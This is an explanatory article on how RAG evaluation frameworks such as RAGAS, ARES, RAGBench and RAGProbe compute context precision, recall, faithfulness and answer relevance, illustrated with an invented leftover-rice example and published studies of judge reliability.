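# How RAGAS, ARES, RAGProbe and RAGBench evaluate retrieval-augmented generation, and why they do not score the web pages an answer cites

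## What a retrieval-augmented system does and which parts can be scored

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a large language model. A search step first fetches text relevant to the question, and the model then writes its answer from that text. Without this step, the model has only what it learned in training, so its knowledge goes out of date. Retraining it is expensive, as Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*, whereas replacing a document in a collection is cheap. Companies use RAG to answer customers' questions from product manuals, and AI search services such as Perplexity and ChatGPT apply it to the web.

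A wrong answer from a retrieval-augmented system can come from a search that missed the right text, or from a model that had the right text and misused it. Between September 2023 and September 2024, four research groups published frameworks that help developers test for both problems automatically: RAGAS, ARES, RAGBench and RAGProbe. All four deal with the fetched text and the answer. None rates the web pages an answer cites, as Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SourceBench*.

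### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the documents into passages (many tools say "chunks"), because a long document mixes several ideas and takes more computing to process, while a very short snippet may be ambiguous. Wu and colleagues consider 128 tokens (words or parts of words) enough for question answering and suggest 512 for summarising, but add that no size suits every case. For the 2024 RAG Track of TREC, a long-running evaluation campaign for search systems, the organisers split about 11 million web documents into 113.5 million passages. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) says that each passage was ten sentences long and started five sentences after the previous one, so neighbouring passages share half their text. This overlap makes it less likely that a cut separates a fact from the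 sentence that explains it.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An index over these vectors lets the software find near matches without comparing the question against every passage. Older keyword methods are still in use, sometimes combined with embeddings. One example is BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

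When a question *q* arrives, the system embeds it too and fetches the *k* most similar passages from the collection *D*, in order of similarity. Wu and colleagues write the process in two lines:

Retriever(*q*, *D*) → *Z* = {*z*₁, …, *z*ₖ}

Generator(*q* combined with *Z*) → answer

Real systems add more steps around retrieval and generation. In the workflow in Sharma's (2025) survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the system may expand the question before searching, it re-ranks the results, and it may check or rewrite the answer at the end. The passages that reach the model for one question make up the context. In the most common design, the software puts them into the prompt with the question and an instruction on how to answer. Many systems also instruct the model to attach citations. Nothing in this design forces the model to keep to the context, and it can still use what it learned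 in training.

### An invented example: leftover rice

Suppose someone asks, "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge, and may I reheat it twice?" This example and its sources are invented and are not food safety advice. The search step returns five passages of four sentences each. The passages ranked 1, 3 and 4 are useful.

| Rank | Invented source | Subject of the passage | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
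| 1 | A food agency's page on leftovers | How soon to chill cooked rice and how long to keep it | Yes |
| 2 | A recipe site | Cooking basmati | No |
| 3 | An undated personal blog | Why to reheat rice only once | Yes |
| 4 | A university page on food poisoning | Bacteria that survive cooking | Yes |
| 5 | A shop | Containers for the fridge | No |

The model's answer makes four claims, a claim being one short statement that a checker can verify by itself:

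- Cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge.
- It should go into the fridge within an hour of cooking.
- Nobody should reheat it more than once.
- Frozen rice keeps for six months.

The passages support all but the last. No passage mentions freezing, so the claim about it is unsupported, which does not make it false.

The evaluators also have a reference answer, which they accept as correct and compare other answers with. It contains three claims: the rice keeps for one day, it may be reheated only once, and it must be steaming hot all the way through. The passages support the first two claims but contain nothing about how hot the rice must get.

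### Retrieved, used and cited

Readers of an AI answer see a handful of links, but the search returned more pages than that, and an unknown number of pages shaped what the model wrote. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the pages returned with the pages cited, using 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it collected about 43 web addresses per prompt on average. It cited 13.3 per cent of the addresses its searches returned, while Grok cited 1.8 per cent and DeepSeek 34.1 per cent. Developers can see both lists for their own applications. According to *Web search*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, the citations in the text cover only the most relevant references, while a separate field lists every address the model consulted and is often longer.

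It is harder to establish whether an answer used a page than whether the system retrieved or cited it. Amani and colleagues split the answers into claims and had models check each claim against the text of the pages. The models' verdicts matched human verdicts 93 per cent of the time. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of all claims were supported by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15 to 20 per cent matched no page.

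Even a match does not prove that the model took the claim from the page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. The model may have read this in a retrieved document, or it may have known the answer from training and then attached a document that agrees, or one that merely praises Berlin's night-life. A document that agrees is a correct citation in either case, so a reader cannot tell whether the model used it. Wallat and colleagues call attaching a source after the fact post-rationalisation, and it accounted for up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiment. The models date from 2024 and the rate may have changed since, but a reader can still check only whether a page supports a claim, not whether the model used the page to produce it.

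Someone studying a commercial service from outside has less information than its developer. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), whose company sells measurements of visibility in AI search, stress in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* that the displayed source list does not show which documents the engine retrieved or read. Logs can also mislead. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 logged answers from the spring of 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to cite nearly everything it visited, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs, because some cited pages were missing from them. Automated RAG tests need the retrieved context as an input, so developers can run them on their own systems far more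 easily than outsiders can run them on ChatGPT.

Given the question, the context, the answer and a reference answer, an evaluator can score several things separately. Context relevance is how much of the context bears on the question. Context precision is how high the useful passages rank, and context recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that the context supports. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's own claims that the context supports, and answer relevance is whether the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true. If the answer cites pages, an evaluator can also score citation support, which is whether a cited page backs the sentence it is attached to, and source quality, which is how good the page is as evidence.

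Scoring only the final answer can hide large differences between models. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the same search results for questions that each need two Wikipedia paragraphs. The search found both paragraphs for only 20.7 per cent of the questions, but the models still answered correctly at nearly equal rates, with Apertus at 30.4 per cent, Gemma 3 at 31.5 and Qwen3.5 at 32.9. Under a stricter standard, a model succeeds if it answers correctly after a successful search or says that it does not know after a failed one. By that standard, Apertus scored 13.8 per cent, Gemma 3 33.7 and Qwen3.5 50.3. Apertus almost never declined to answer. Whether that is a fault depends on the application, and the stricter standard counts a lucky correct guess as a failure, but a developer choosing among the three models would want to know about the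 difference.

### Why developers wanted model judges

Such scores traditionally come from paid human readers. At TREC, assessors funded by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. Participants could cite up to twenty passages per sentence, and the budget did not cover checking them all, so the assessors checked only the first passage cited for each sentence. This still required about 11,000 judgements across 45 submitted systems and 36 questions.

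A developer who checks answers by hand must do so again after every change to the system. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) varied four settings of a small test system, which gave 32 versions: the search method, the number of passages, the language model and the prompt. Testing each version on 100 questions would produce 3,200 answers, and someone would have to read each one alongside its passages. In a field such as law or medicine, the readers must be experts.

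A judge is a model that scores the output of another system. In the simplest case, a developer writes a prompt with the question, the passages, the answer and a definition of what to look for, and a general-purpose language model returns a label or a number. A developer can instead train a smaller model for this one task. Using language models as judges gained ground with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which reported that strong models agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. By April 2025, the review *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (2025) had counted 41 papers that used language models to judge RAG systems.

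Language models look less reliable at deciding whether a passage supports a sentence than at choosing between two chatbot answers. In the TREC results, GPT-4o and the human assessors chose the same label (full, partial or no support) in 56 per cent of cases. Agreement rose to 72 per cent when the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first, though some of that rise may be because the label swayed them. GPT-4o was also more lenient, marking 1,211 of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs as unsupported, while the humans marked 2,338.

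The human assessors were not necessarily right. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-assess 537 pairs, and this person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original assessors. Agreement was weak in both cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the assessors. Every judge is evaluated against human labels, and here the human labels were inconsistent with each other.

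### Four frameworks of different kinds

RAGAS (Es, James and colleagues, September 2023) is a set of metrics, each of which combines prompts to a general-purpose model with simple arithmetic on the replies. The original three needed no reference answers, because developers building a system usually have none.

ARES, a method for training judges by Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), appeared two months later. The developer has a language model write questions and answers from passages in their own collection, then trains three small judges on this synthetic data. The developer then uses about 150 or more human-labelled examples to correct the judges' average scores and put a confidence interval around them.

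RAGBench, from July 2024, is a labelled dataset. Friel and colleagues at the company Galileo assembled 100,000 examples from twelve existing collections and had GPT-4 label them for four measures. Developers can train judges on it and compare their results on the same data.

Sivasothy, Barnett and colleagues at Deakin University published RAGProbe, a question generator, in September 2024. They observe that testing a RAG system is mostly manual trial and error. RAGProbe follows six evaluation scenarios to write questions that are likely to make a system fail, for instance by combining several questions into one.

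RAGAS or an ARES judge could score the rice answer, RAGBench could help show whether a judge is reliable, and RAGProbe could have generated the question. Because the four do different jobs, it makes little sense to ask which one scores the answer best.

### Closed corpus and open web

These frameworks were mostly tested on closed corpora, meaning fixed document collections chosen by a system's owner. RAGAS used 50 Wikipedia pages, and ARES drew largely on Wikipedia and news articles. Ten of the twelve collections in RAGBench consist of material such as research papers, contracts, financial reports, a Jeep manual and Wikipedia articles. The other two contain web pages or Google search results, and one of them, MS MARCO, is also one of RAGProbe's three datasets. Even these collections do not test a system on the open web, because once the pages are copied into a dataset, they stop changing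 and every system searches the same material.

AI search works differently. In the service AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers developers, the model decides whether it needs current information, sends one or more queries to a web index, receives titles, addresses and snippets, and may rephrase the query and search again. OpenAI's tool also lets reasoning models open a page and search within it. Amani and colleagues found a median of two to four queries per prompt, depending on the service, and the results differed widely. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. Nobody has vetted these pages in advance, whereas a company has presumably vetted its own manuals.

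The results also change from one run to the next. Mehri and colleagues put 100 queries to ChatGPT in July 2026, three times on each of twelve occasions over six days, and compared the websites it cited. Two answers to the same query on the same occasion shared, on average, 30.4% of the sites that appeared in either answer. For answers from different days, the average was 27.9%. A score for one answer on the open web therefore reflects only one of the sets of sources that the same query could have produced. On a closed corpus, the same question will normally bring back the same passages until someone changes the documents or the settings.

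## Context precision and context recall in RAGAS

The 2023 RAGAS paper by Es and colleagues scored retrieval with a measure called context relevance. Context precision and context recall are not in that paper and came later, with the software library. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds RAGAS for the programming language R, implements both as core scores, along with faithfulness and answer relevance. Some papers, such as *QuIM-RAG* (2025), still report context relevance under the RAGAS name, so two papers that both evaluate retrieval "with RAGAS" may have measured different things.

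### Context relevance, the 2023 formula

Es and colleagues wanted a context to contain only what the question needs, because long contexts cost money and models make poorer use of them. They gave the judge the question and the passages and told it to copy out, unchanged, the sentences that could help with an answer. If it found none, it was to reply "Insufficient Information". The score is a simple ratio:

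Context relevance = sentences the judge copies out ÷ all sentences in the context

The context for the rice question has twenty sentences. If the judge extracts two sentences from each of the three useful passages, context relevance is 6/20 = 0.30. Without the recipe site and the shop, the score would be 6/12 = 0.50. Useless text lowers the score wherever it appears in the list.

The absolute score means little because it depends on how the developer split the documents. If a question needs a single fact, one sentence may contain it, and then even a perfect search scores only 1/20 = 0.05 when the retrieved text is 20 sentences long. RAGBench's version uses the length of the relevant text instead of the number of sentences. The RAGAS score was also the hardest of the three original scores to automate, agreeing with human annotators in 70 per cent of comparisons.

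### Context precision

Ragas' *Context Precision*, a page in the library's documentation, sets out the calculation. The judge takes the passages one by one and marks each as useful or not, going by the text alone, whoever published it. The software then works down the ranking. At each rank *i*, precision@*i* is the share of the first *i* passages that are useful. With *v*ᵢ = 1 for a useful passage and 0 for a useless one, the score is:

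Context precision = Σ (precision@*i* × *v*ᵢ) ÷ Σ *v*ᵢ

Because *v*ᵢ is 0 for useless passages, only the ranks of useful ones enter the sum, and the denominator is the number of useful passages. In the rice example, these have ranks 1, 3 and 4. Precision is 1/1 at rank 1, 2/3 at rank 3 and 3/4 at rank 4, so the score is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81. Other arrangements of five passages give other scores:

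| Ranks of the useful passages | Calculation | Context precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3)/3 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 4 (the rice example) | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 | 0.81 |
| 2, 3, 5 | (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 | 0.59 |
| 3, 4, 5 | (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/3 | 0.48 |
| 1 only | (1/1)/1 | 1.00 |
| 2 only | (1/2)/1 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 5 | (1/1 + 2/5)/2 | 0.70 |

One useful passage followed by four useless ones gets a perfect context precision score. As Rehman and colleagues point out, nothing below the last useful passage affects the score, so context precision does not measure how much irrelevant text the model receives. Context relevance was meant to measure that. If the five passages contained 20 sentences and the judge copied two from the useful one, context relevance would be 2/20 = 0.10.

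A search can also score lower despite returning more useful passages. In the table, a search that returns three useful passages at ranks 3, 4 and 5 scores slightly less than one that returns a single useful passage at rank 2. A search with a useful passage at rank 1 drops from 1.00 to 0.70 when it finds another at rank 5. Useful passages that the search missed do not affect the score, because the denominator includes only those it returned. A developer who tried to maximise context precision alone could do well by fetching one passage per question.

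Published descriptions of the formula also disagree. The documentation describes the score in words as the mean of precision over every passage in the context. Taken literally, that would give (1/1 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 3/5)/5 = 0.70 for the rice question, while the formula on the same page gives 0.81. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which lists the metric but does not vet its entries, has much the same mismatch between words and formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a formula that divides by the number of passages retrieved, which gives 0.48. With that formula, a retriever that returns five passages and ranks the three useful ones first scores only 0.60. Context precision scores from different reports may therefore not be comparable if their formulas use different denominators.

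### Variants with and without a reference answer

In the standard version, the judge compares each passage with a reference answer and counts the passage as useful if it helps to arrive at that answer. Developers without reference answers can use a variant called context utilization, in which the judge compares each passage with the system's own answer.

Context utilization needs no reference answer, but a wrong answer can raise it. Suppose the recipe site's passage had stated that cooked rice keeps for five days, and the system's answer had included the same error. A judge with the reference answer would mark the passage as useless, but a judge with only the system's answer would probably mark it as useful, because the answer agrees with it. The useful passages would then be those ranked 1 to 4, and the score would rise from 0.81 to 1.00.

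Two more variants need no judge, but someone must first select the correct passages for each question. One compares each retrieved passage with the selected ones by a measure such as Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits that turn one text into another. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, tried the library's string-based scores on a telecommunications company's documents and found that they tracked ordinary recall very weakly. This is probably because the company's annotators had selected pieces of text from 1 to 202 words long, and edit distance means little when one text is much longer than the other.

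The other variant compares passage IDs. It is the share of retrieved IDs that are on the list of correct ones, which is 2 of 4 in the documentation's example. Despite the shared name, the order of the passages doesn't affect this score. If the correct list held the IDs of the three useful rice passages, the score would be 3/5 = 0.60.

### Context recall

To compute *Context Recall* in Ragas, the judge splits the reference answer into claims and then decides whether the retrieved passages support each one.

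Context recall = claims in the reference answer that the context supports ÷ all claims in the reference answer

For the rice question, the passages support two of the three claims in the reference answer, all but the one about steaming hot rice, so context recall is 2/3, or about 0.67. The order of the passages does not affect the score.

Every version of context recall needs a reference of some kind. A judge can tell whether a passage is useful by reading it, but it needs a list of what should be there to identify what is missing. Context recall thus gives up one of the main attractions of the original framework, which worked without reference answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still introduces RAGAS as reference-free, directly above sample code that supplies reference answers and computes context recall.

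The score is only as reliable as the reference answer. The rice reference doesn't include the advice to put rice in the fridge within an hour, so a search that missed this advice would lose no points. If the reference had also left out the claim about steaming hot rice, the same five passages would score 2/2 = 1.00. An outdated reference is worse, because the search then scores well for finding passages that support old advice. All claims also count equally, so missing a safety warning lowers the score as much as missing a detail about containers.

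### How reliable the judge's verdicts are

An example in the RAGAS documentation shows how a judge can go wrong. The reference answer is that the Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, and the only retrieved passage reads "Paris is the capital of France." The documentation gives a context recall of 1.0, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the judge, even though the passage does not mention the tower. The judge may have relied on what it learned in training, or it may have accepted the passage because it was about Paris. A developer who saw this score would wrongly conclude that the search had found the fact.

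Rehman and colleagues measured how often such disagreement occurs. They asked 30 questions about each of three texts (an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*) and retrieved five passages per question. Two people and GPT-4o mini judged the same 450 passages and 130 reference claims. For context precision, the software queried the model three times about each passage and took the majority verdict.

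The two people agreed on whether a passage was useful in 95 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the text, and the model's judgements matched theirs in 81 to 88 per cent. Cohen's kappa was 0.89 to 0.93 between the people and 0.59 to 0.72 between the model and the people. The model's average context precision was also 0.03 to 0.09 higher than theirs on all three texts. A difference of that size matters to a developer deciding whether an improvement from 0.85 to 0.90 is real, although a judge that scores both versions too high may still rank them correctly.

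For context recall, the model's labels matched the people's on 94 per cent of claims for the textbook and 99 per cent for the policy brief, but only 82 per cent for *Alice*. Its average score for *Alice* was 0.83, while the people's was 0.98, so the model labelled as missing some information that the people considered present. The test was easy because all questions had answers in the documents and nearly all claims had support, so it contained few of the retrieval failures that developers want a judge to catch.

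### What a developer can fix with the two scores

Low context recall means that facts in the reference answer did not reach the model. For the rice question, the developer would search the collection for the missing advice about steaming hot rice. If no document contains it, someone has to add one. If a document contains it but the passage ranked ninth, the developer can fetch more passages or change the search method. The document may also have been split badly, for instance between "it must be steaming hot" and the sentence that mentions rice. Fetching more passages should not lower context recall unless the judge makes an error, but it adds text that the model must read and the developer must pay for.

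Low context precision with high context recall means that the needed text was retrieved but ranked below irrelevant passages. The usual remedy is a re-ranker, a second model that scores each passage against the question and reorders the list. When both scores are high and the answers are still bad, the problem is probably the language model or its prompt, though a developer should read a few of the cases before trusting that diagnosis.

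The scores can also mislead developers who compute them on the full retrieved text, because many systems trim that text to fit a length limit before the model sees it. *Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) tested the effect of trimming on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several documents, using a small model with 3 billion parameters and a limit of 160 tokens. Even when the search had found all the needed documents, the answer did not appear word for word in the trimmed text for 27 per cent of questions, though in a minority of these it was there in other words. Mean F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, was 0.61 when the answer survived trimming and 0.20 when it did not. The limit was very tight, barely more than one passage of the 128 tokens that Wu and colleagues consider enough for question answering. The loss should be smaller with larger limits, but developers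 should still compute both scores on the text that the model received.

### Do retrieval scores predict good answers?

A retrieval score is worth improving only if the answers improve with it. Most recent tests of this link use older search measures that resemble the two RAGAS scores. Their results are correlations, where 1 means two scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

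*Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) tests the measure closest to context recall. Samuel and colleagues connected 15 search set-ups to four RAG pipelines and ran them on 19 report requests and 55 shorter questions, for which TREC's assessors had already listed the facts a good answer should contain. They measured what share of these facts appeared in the top 20 documents and what share the answer covered with a citation to a document containing the fact. For individual questions, the correlation between the two shares was between 0.22 and 0.49, depending on the pipeline and the question set. A standard ranking measure that credits documents for relevance, whatever facts they contain, correlated with the answer's coverage about as well on the short questions (0.29 to 0.35) but hardly at all on the report requests (−0.02 to 0.14).

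The correlation was often much stronger when Samuel and colleagues averaged over all the report requests and compared the search set-ups. It was 0.83 in a pipeline that searched once, but 0.16 in one that read the results, looked for gaps and searched again, probably because repeated searching made up for a weak search engine. AI search on the open web looks more like the second pipeline. The figures are rough because each is based on 15 set-ups. The same model, Llama-70B, also wrote the answers and decided which documents contained which facts for the short questions, which may have inflated some of the agreement.

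Average precision is the nearest equivalent to context precision and uses the same calculation over ranks. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) drew ten random sets of five passages for each question from the 25 that the search had ranked highest, and tested whether sets with better scores led to correct answers more often. Across five datasets and six models, the correlation for average precision ranged from 0.23 to 0.75. Plain precision, the share of passages that are useful regardless of rank, correlated more strongly in all 30 combinations. These correlations are partly a result of the design, because half the sets contained no useful passage and an answer could count as correct only if its set contained one.

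That result casts doubt on the weight that context precision gives to rank. People read search results from the top and often stop early, but a model receives all the passages at once. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested four models with the top five passages in five different orders, including a random one. For Llama 70B, accuracy stayed between 74.3 and 75.5 per cent. For Qwen 7B it varied more, from 68.5 to 71.7 per cent, and the original ranking did worst. No order differed significantly from random shuffling.

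Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, found that order does matter. They gave Llama 3 8B up to 15 short passages and measured how much more similar its answers were to known relevant documents than answers it wrote without passages. On 6,980 questions, 15 passages from a strong re-ranker improved this similarity by 9.2 per cent in the normal order and by 6.1 per cent in reverse. With five passages, the figures were 9.4 and 8.0 per cent. Similarity to a relevant document is a looser standard than a correct answer, so the study by Cuconasu and colleagues seems the better guide for factual questions with short answers. Rank matters more when the software trims the list, because it usually drops the passages at the bottom.

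Neither RAGAS score distinguishes harmless useless passages from misleading ones. The shop's page about containers is harmless, but a passage that only appears to answer the question can mislead the model. Trappolini and colleagues gave models one useful passage and four useless ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the useless passages were misleading than when they were harmless, but context precision would be the same in both cases if the useful passage had the same rank. Cuconasu and colleagues found at least one strongly misleading passage in the top ten for over 60 per cent of questions. Better search engines returned more of them, since a misleading passage looks a lot like a relevant one.

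Trappolini and colleagues propose a score that takes this into account. They show the model each passage alone and measure the probability that it attempts an answer instead of declining. This probability raises the score for useful passages and lowers it, at one third of the weight, for useless ones. The new score correlated with correct answers better than average precision did in all 30 combinations. A version that also learned a weight for each position did hardly any better, which is more evidence that order matters little. Unlike context precision, the score does not work with commercial models that return text without probabilities.

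Brabant's test is closer to what a company would do before adopting a metric. Two evaluators used a 1-to-5 scale to rate a system's answers to 96 questions about a company's documents, and their ratings correlated at 0.85. The share of the correct words that the search had retrieved correlated at 0.35 with their average rating. The correlation fell to 0.05 when Brabant counted a search as successful for finding any part of the right document, so developers who measure recall by document may learn almost nothing about the quality of their answers.

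Claim recall, a judge-based retrieval score from another evaluation library, RAGChecker, did far better in the same test. It works much like context recall and came close to 0.7. Brabant distrusts this figure because the company tested only one system, and some questions are easier than others. A metric that measured only how easy a question is would also correlate with the ratings, but it would give every system the same score. Brabant therefore recommends testing at least two RAG systems, so that a developer can see whether the metric gives the better answer to the same question a higher score.

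## Faithfulness and answer relevance in RAGAS

Of the four core RAGAS scores, faithfulness and answer relevance measure the quality of the model's answer, while context precision and context recall measure the quality of the search. The library still computes faithfulness and answer relevance with the basic procedures that Es and colleagues published in 2023.

### How the judge computes faithfulness

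The judge first receives the question and the answer, without the context, and breaks each sentence of the answer into one or more short claims. It then receives the context and the claims. For each claim, it writes a brief explanation and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the context supports it.

Faithfulness = claims in the answer that the context supports ÷ all claims in the answer

The rice answer makes four claims and the passages support three, so its faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75. In the example from *Faithfulness*, a page in the Ragas documentation, the context gives Einstein's birth date as 14 March 1879, and the answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The judge accepts the country and rejects the date, so the score is 1/2. A claim that the context contradicts, like the wrong date, lowers the score as much as a claim that the context never mentions, like the one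 about frozen rice.

DeepEval, a rival to RAGAS, instead counts a claim as faithful unless the context contradicts it, so the rice answer would score 4/4. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers that a model wrote with no context scored 0.978 on DeepEval's faithfulness metric, above the 0.893 to 0.902 of the systems that retrieved passages, because an empty context can't contradict a claim. Such answers should score close to 0 under the RAGAS definition, which counts only claims that the context supports.

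For the second step, a developer can replace the general-purpose model with HHEM-2.1-Open (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), a classifier that Vectara trained to detect text that its source does not support. It is free and has only about 110 million parameters, so it runs on an ordinary processor. The developer still needs a language model to split the answer into claims.

### How the split changes the score

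The number of claims is the denominator of the score, and nothing in the definition fixes how finely the judge should cut. The rice answer can get four different scores although its content stays the same:

| What the judge does with the rice answer | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Finds four claims and rejects the one about freezing | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Merges the claims about storage time and the first hour | 2/3 | 0.67 |
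| Splits the freezing claim into "rice can be frozen" and "it keeps for six months" | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| Merges the storage times for fridge and freezer, and accepts the result | 3/3 | 1.00 |

The last row is the most worrying because the unsupported claim disappears. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this error in its analysis of misclassified claims, where models repeatedly treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of the parts.

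Engineers at the telecommunications company Ericsson changed the RAGAS code to save every intermediate output and found that the judge split statements into claims unevenly. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge paraphrased some simple statements into several claims and did not fully break down some complex ones. In one case the system answered in a single sentence that one mobile network feature was a prerequisite for another, which matched the reference answer. The judge produced three verdicts from that sentence, all negative, and the answer scored 0.

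In two of their examples, the system also said it had found no answer in the passage. One of these responses scored 0 and the other 1. A refusal makes no claim about the subject, so the judge checks statements about the question or the passage instead, and the score is close to arbitrary.

Splitting an answer into claims rarely distorts what it says, though. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and three claims were missing. The method of splitting may not matter much either, if the goal is only to decide whether an answer contains any unsupported claim. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared extracting claims one sentence at a time with extracting them from the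 whole answer. On question answering, the sentence-by-sentence method caught 89 per cent of unfaithful answers and the whole-answer method caught 83 per cent. The sentence-by-sentence method raised slightly more false alarms, and overall performance was almost identical. Splitting matters more for a score that reports the share of supported claims, because every extra or missing claim changes it.

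The length and style of the answer also affect the score. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had a model answer 50 questions from the same passages under three instructions. Scores averaged 0.82 for answers of one short sentence, 0.86 with no instruction about length, and 0.64 for detailed answers. Most of this difference is probably real, because a model that elaborates has more chances to add something the passages lack. But in another test, a prompt that told the model to cite a passage for each claim and to admit when the context was insufficient scored 0.16 to 0.18 higher than a one-sentence prompt. A developer who compares two search methods should therefore keep the answer prompt the same, or the prompt may account for most of the difference.

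### True claims that the context omits

The claim that frozen rice keeps for six months may well be true, but by definition it still lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.75. Whether this is a defect depends on the use. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so an answer from the model's memory is risky even when it is right. A cook who asks about rice would probably find the extra sentence useful.

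Human annotators run into the same difficulty. In FaithBench, a collection of 750 summaries written by ten language models, annotators used a separate label, "benign", for content that is true by general knowledge but absent from the article. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) left these summaries out of their main accuracy test as too ambiguous. When they gave 84 benign summaries to their best judge, it rated 50 as faithful and rejected 34. So a judge sometimes marks down true but unsupported claims, as the definition requires, and sometimes accepts them, perhaps because it learned the facts in training. If so, the faithfulness score depends partly on which facts the judge has learned.

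### How the judge computes answer relevance

Answer relevance works backwards. The judge receives the answer and writes questions that it would fit. An embedding model turns these questions and the real one into vectors, and the score is the average similarity between them:

Answer relevance = (1/*n*) Σ cos(*E*(*q*), *E*(*q*ᵢ))

Here *q* is the real question, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the generated ones, *E* converts a text to a vector, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the library generates three questions by default. The idea is that a reader could guess the question from a good answer. If someone asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer is only that France is in western Europe, the generated questions will all be about location, so they will be less similar to the real question. An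 answer about rice would lose points in the same way if it left out reheating or included irrelevant recipes.

The calculation uses neither the context nor a reference answer, so the score does not measure whether the answer is true. If the answer had said that cooked rice keeps for five days, the judge would still have written something like "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?", and the score would hardly have changed. Es and colleagues intended this and left fact-checking to the faithfulness metric.

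The averaging has one exception, for answers that commit to nothing, such as "I don't know". The instructions for writing the questions also ask the judge to flag these answers. In AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which rebuilds the metric with the original instructions, the score becomes 0 if the judge flags the answer every time. That is fair when the answer is evasive, but not when the system correctly says it does not know. The company annotators in Brabant's study wrote 15 questions whose answers were not in the documents, and averaging answer relevance over such questions penalizes the system for behaving correctly.

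The size of the score is also hard to interpret. In the documentation's own example, someone asks when the first Super Bowl took place and the answer gives the date in one sentence. The answer could hardly be more relevant, but it scores 0.917. Roychowdhury and colleagues object that cosine similarities depend on the embedding model and can be high even for unrelated sentences. In their results, with the same model writing and judging the answers, average answer relevance was 0.55 with one embedding model and 0.90 with another on questions where the search had found the right passage. In each set-up, the average was at most 0.05 lower when the search had found the wrong passage. A developer can compare two versions of a system if the judge and the embedding model stay fixed, but a target such as "at least 0.8" means nothing by itself.

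### The WikiEval test

Es and colleagues tested the three original scores on WikiEval, a dataset they built for the purpose. They picked 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which the model they used, GPT-3.5, had not seen in training. ChatGPT wrote a question from each page's introduction and then answered it with that introduction as context.

For each question, Es and colleagues also made a worse alternative for each measure, and two annotators chose the better of each pair. For faithfulness, the alternative was an answer that ChatGPT wrote without the page. For answer relevance, it was an answer that ChatGPT was told to make incomplete. For context relevance, it was the context padded with related but less useful sentences. The annotators agreed about 95 per cent of the time on faithfulness and context relevance and 90 per cent on answer relevance, and settled the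 rest by discussion.

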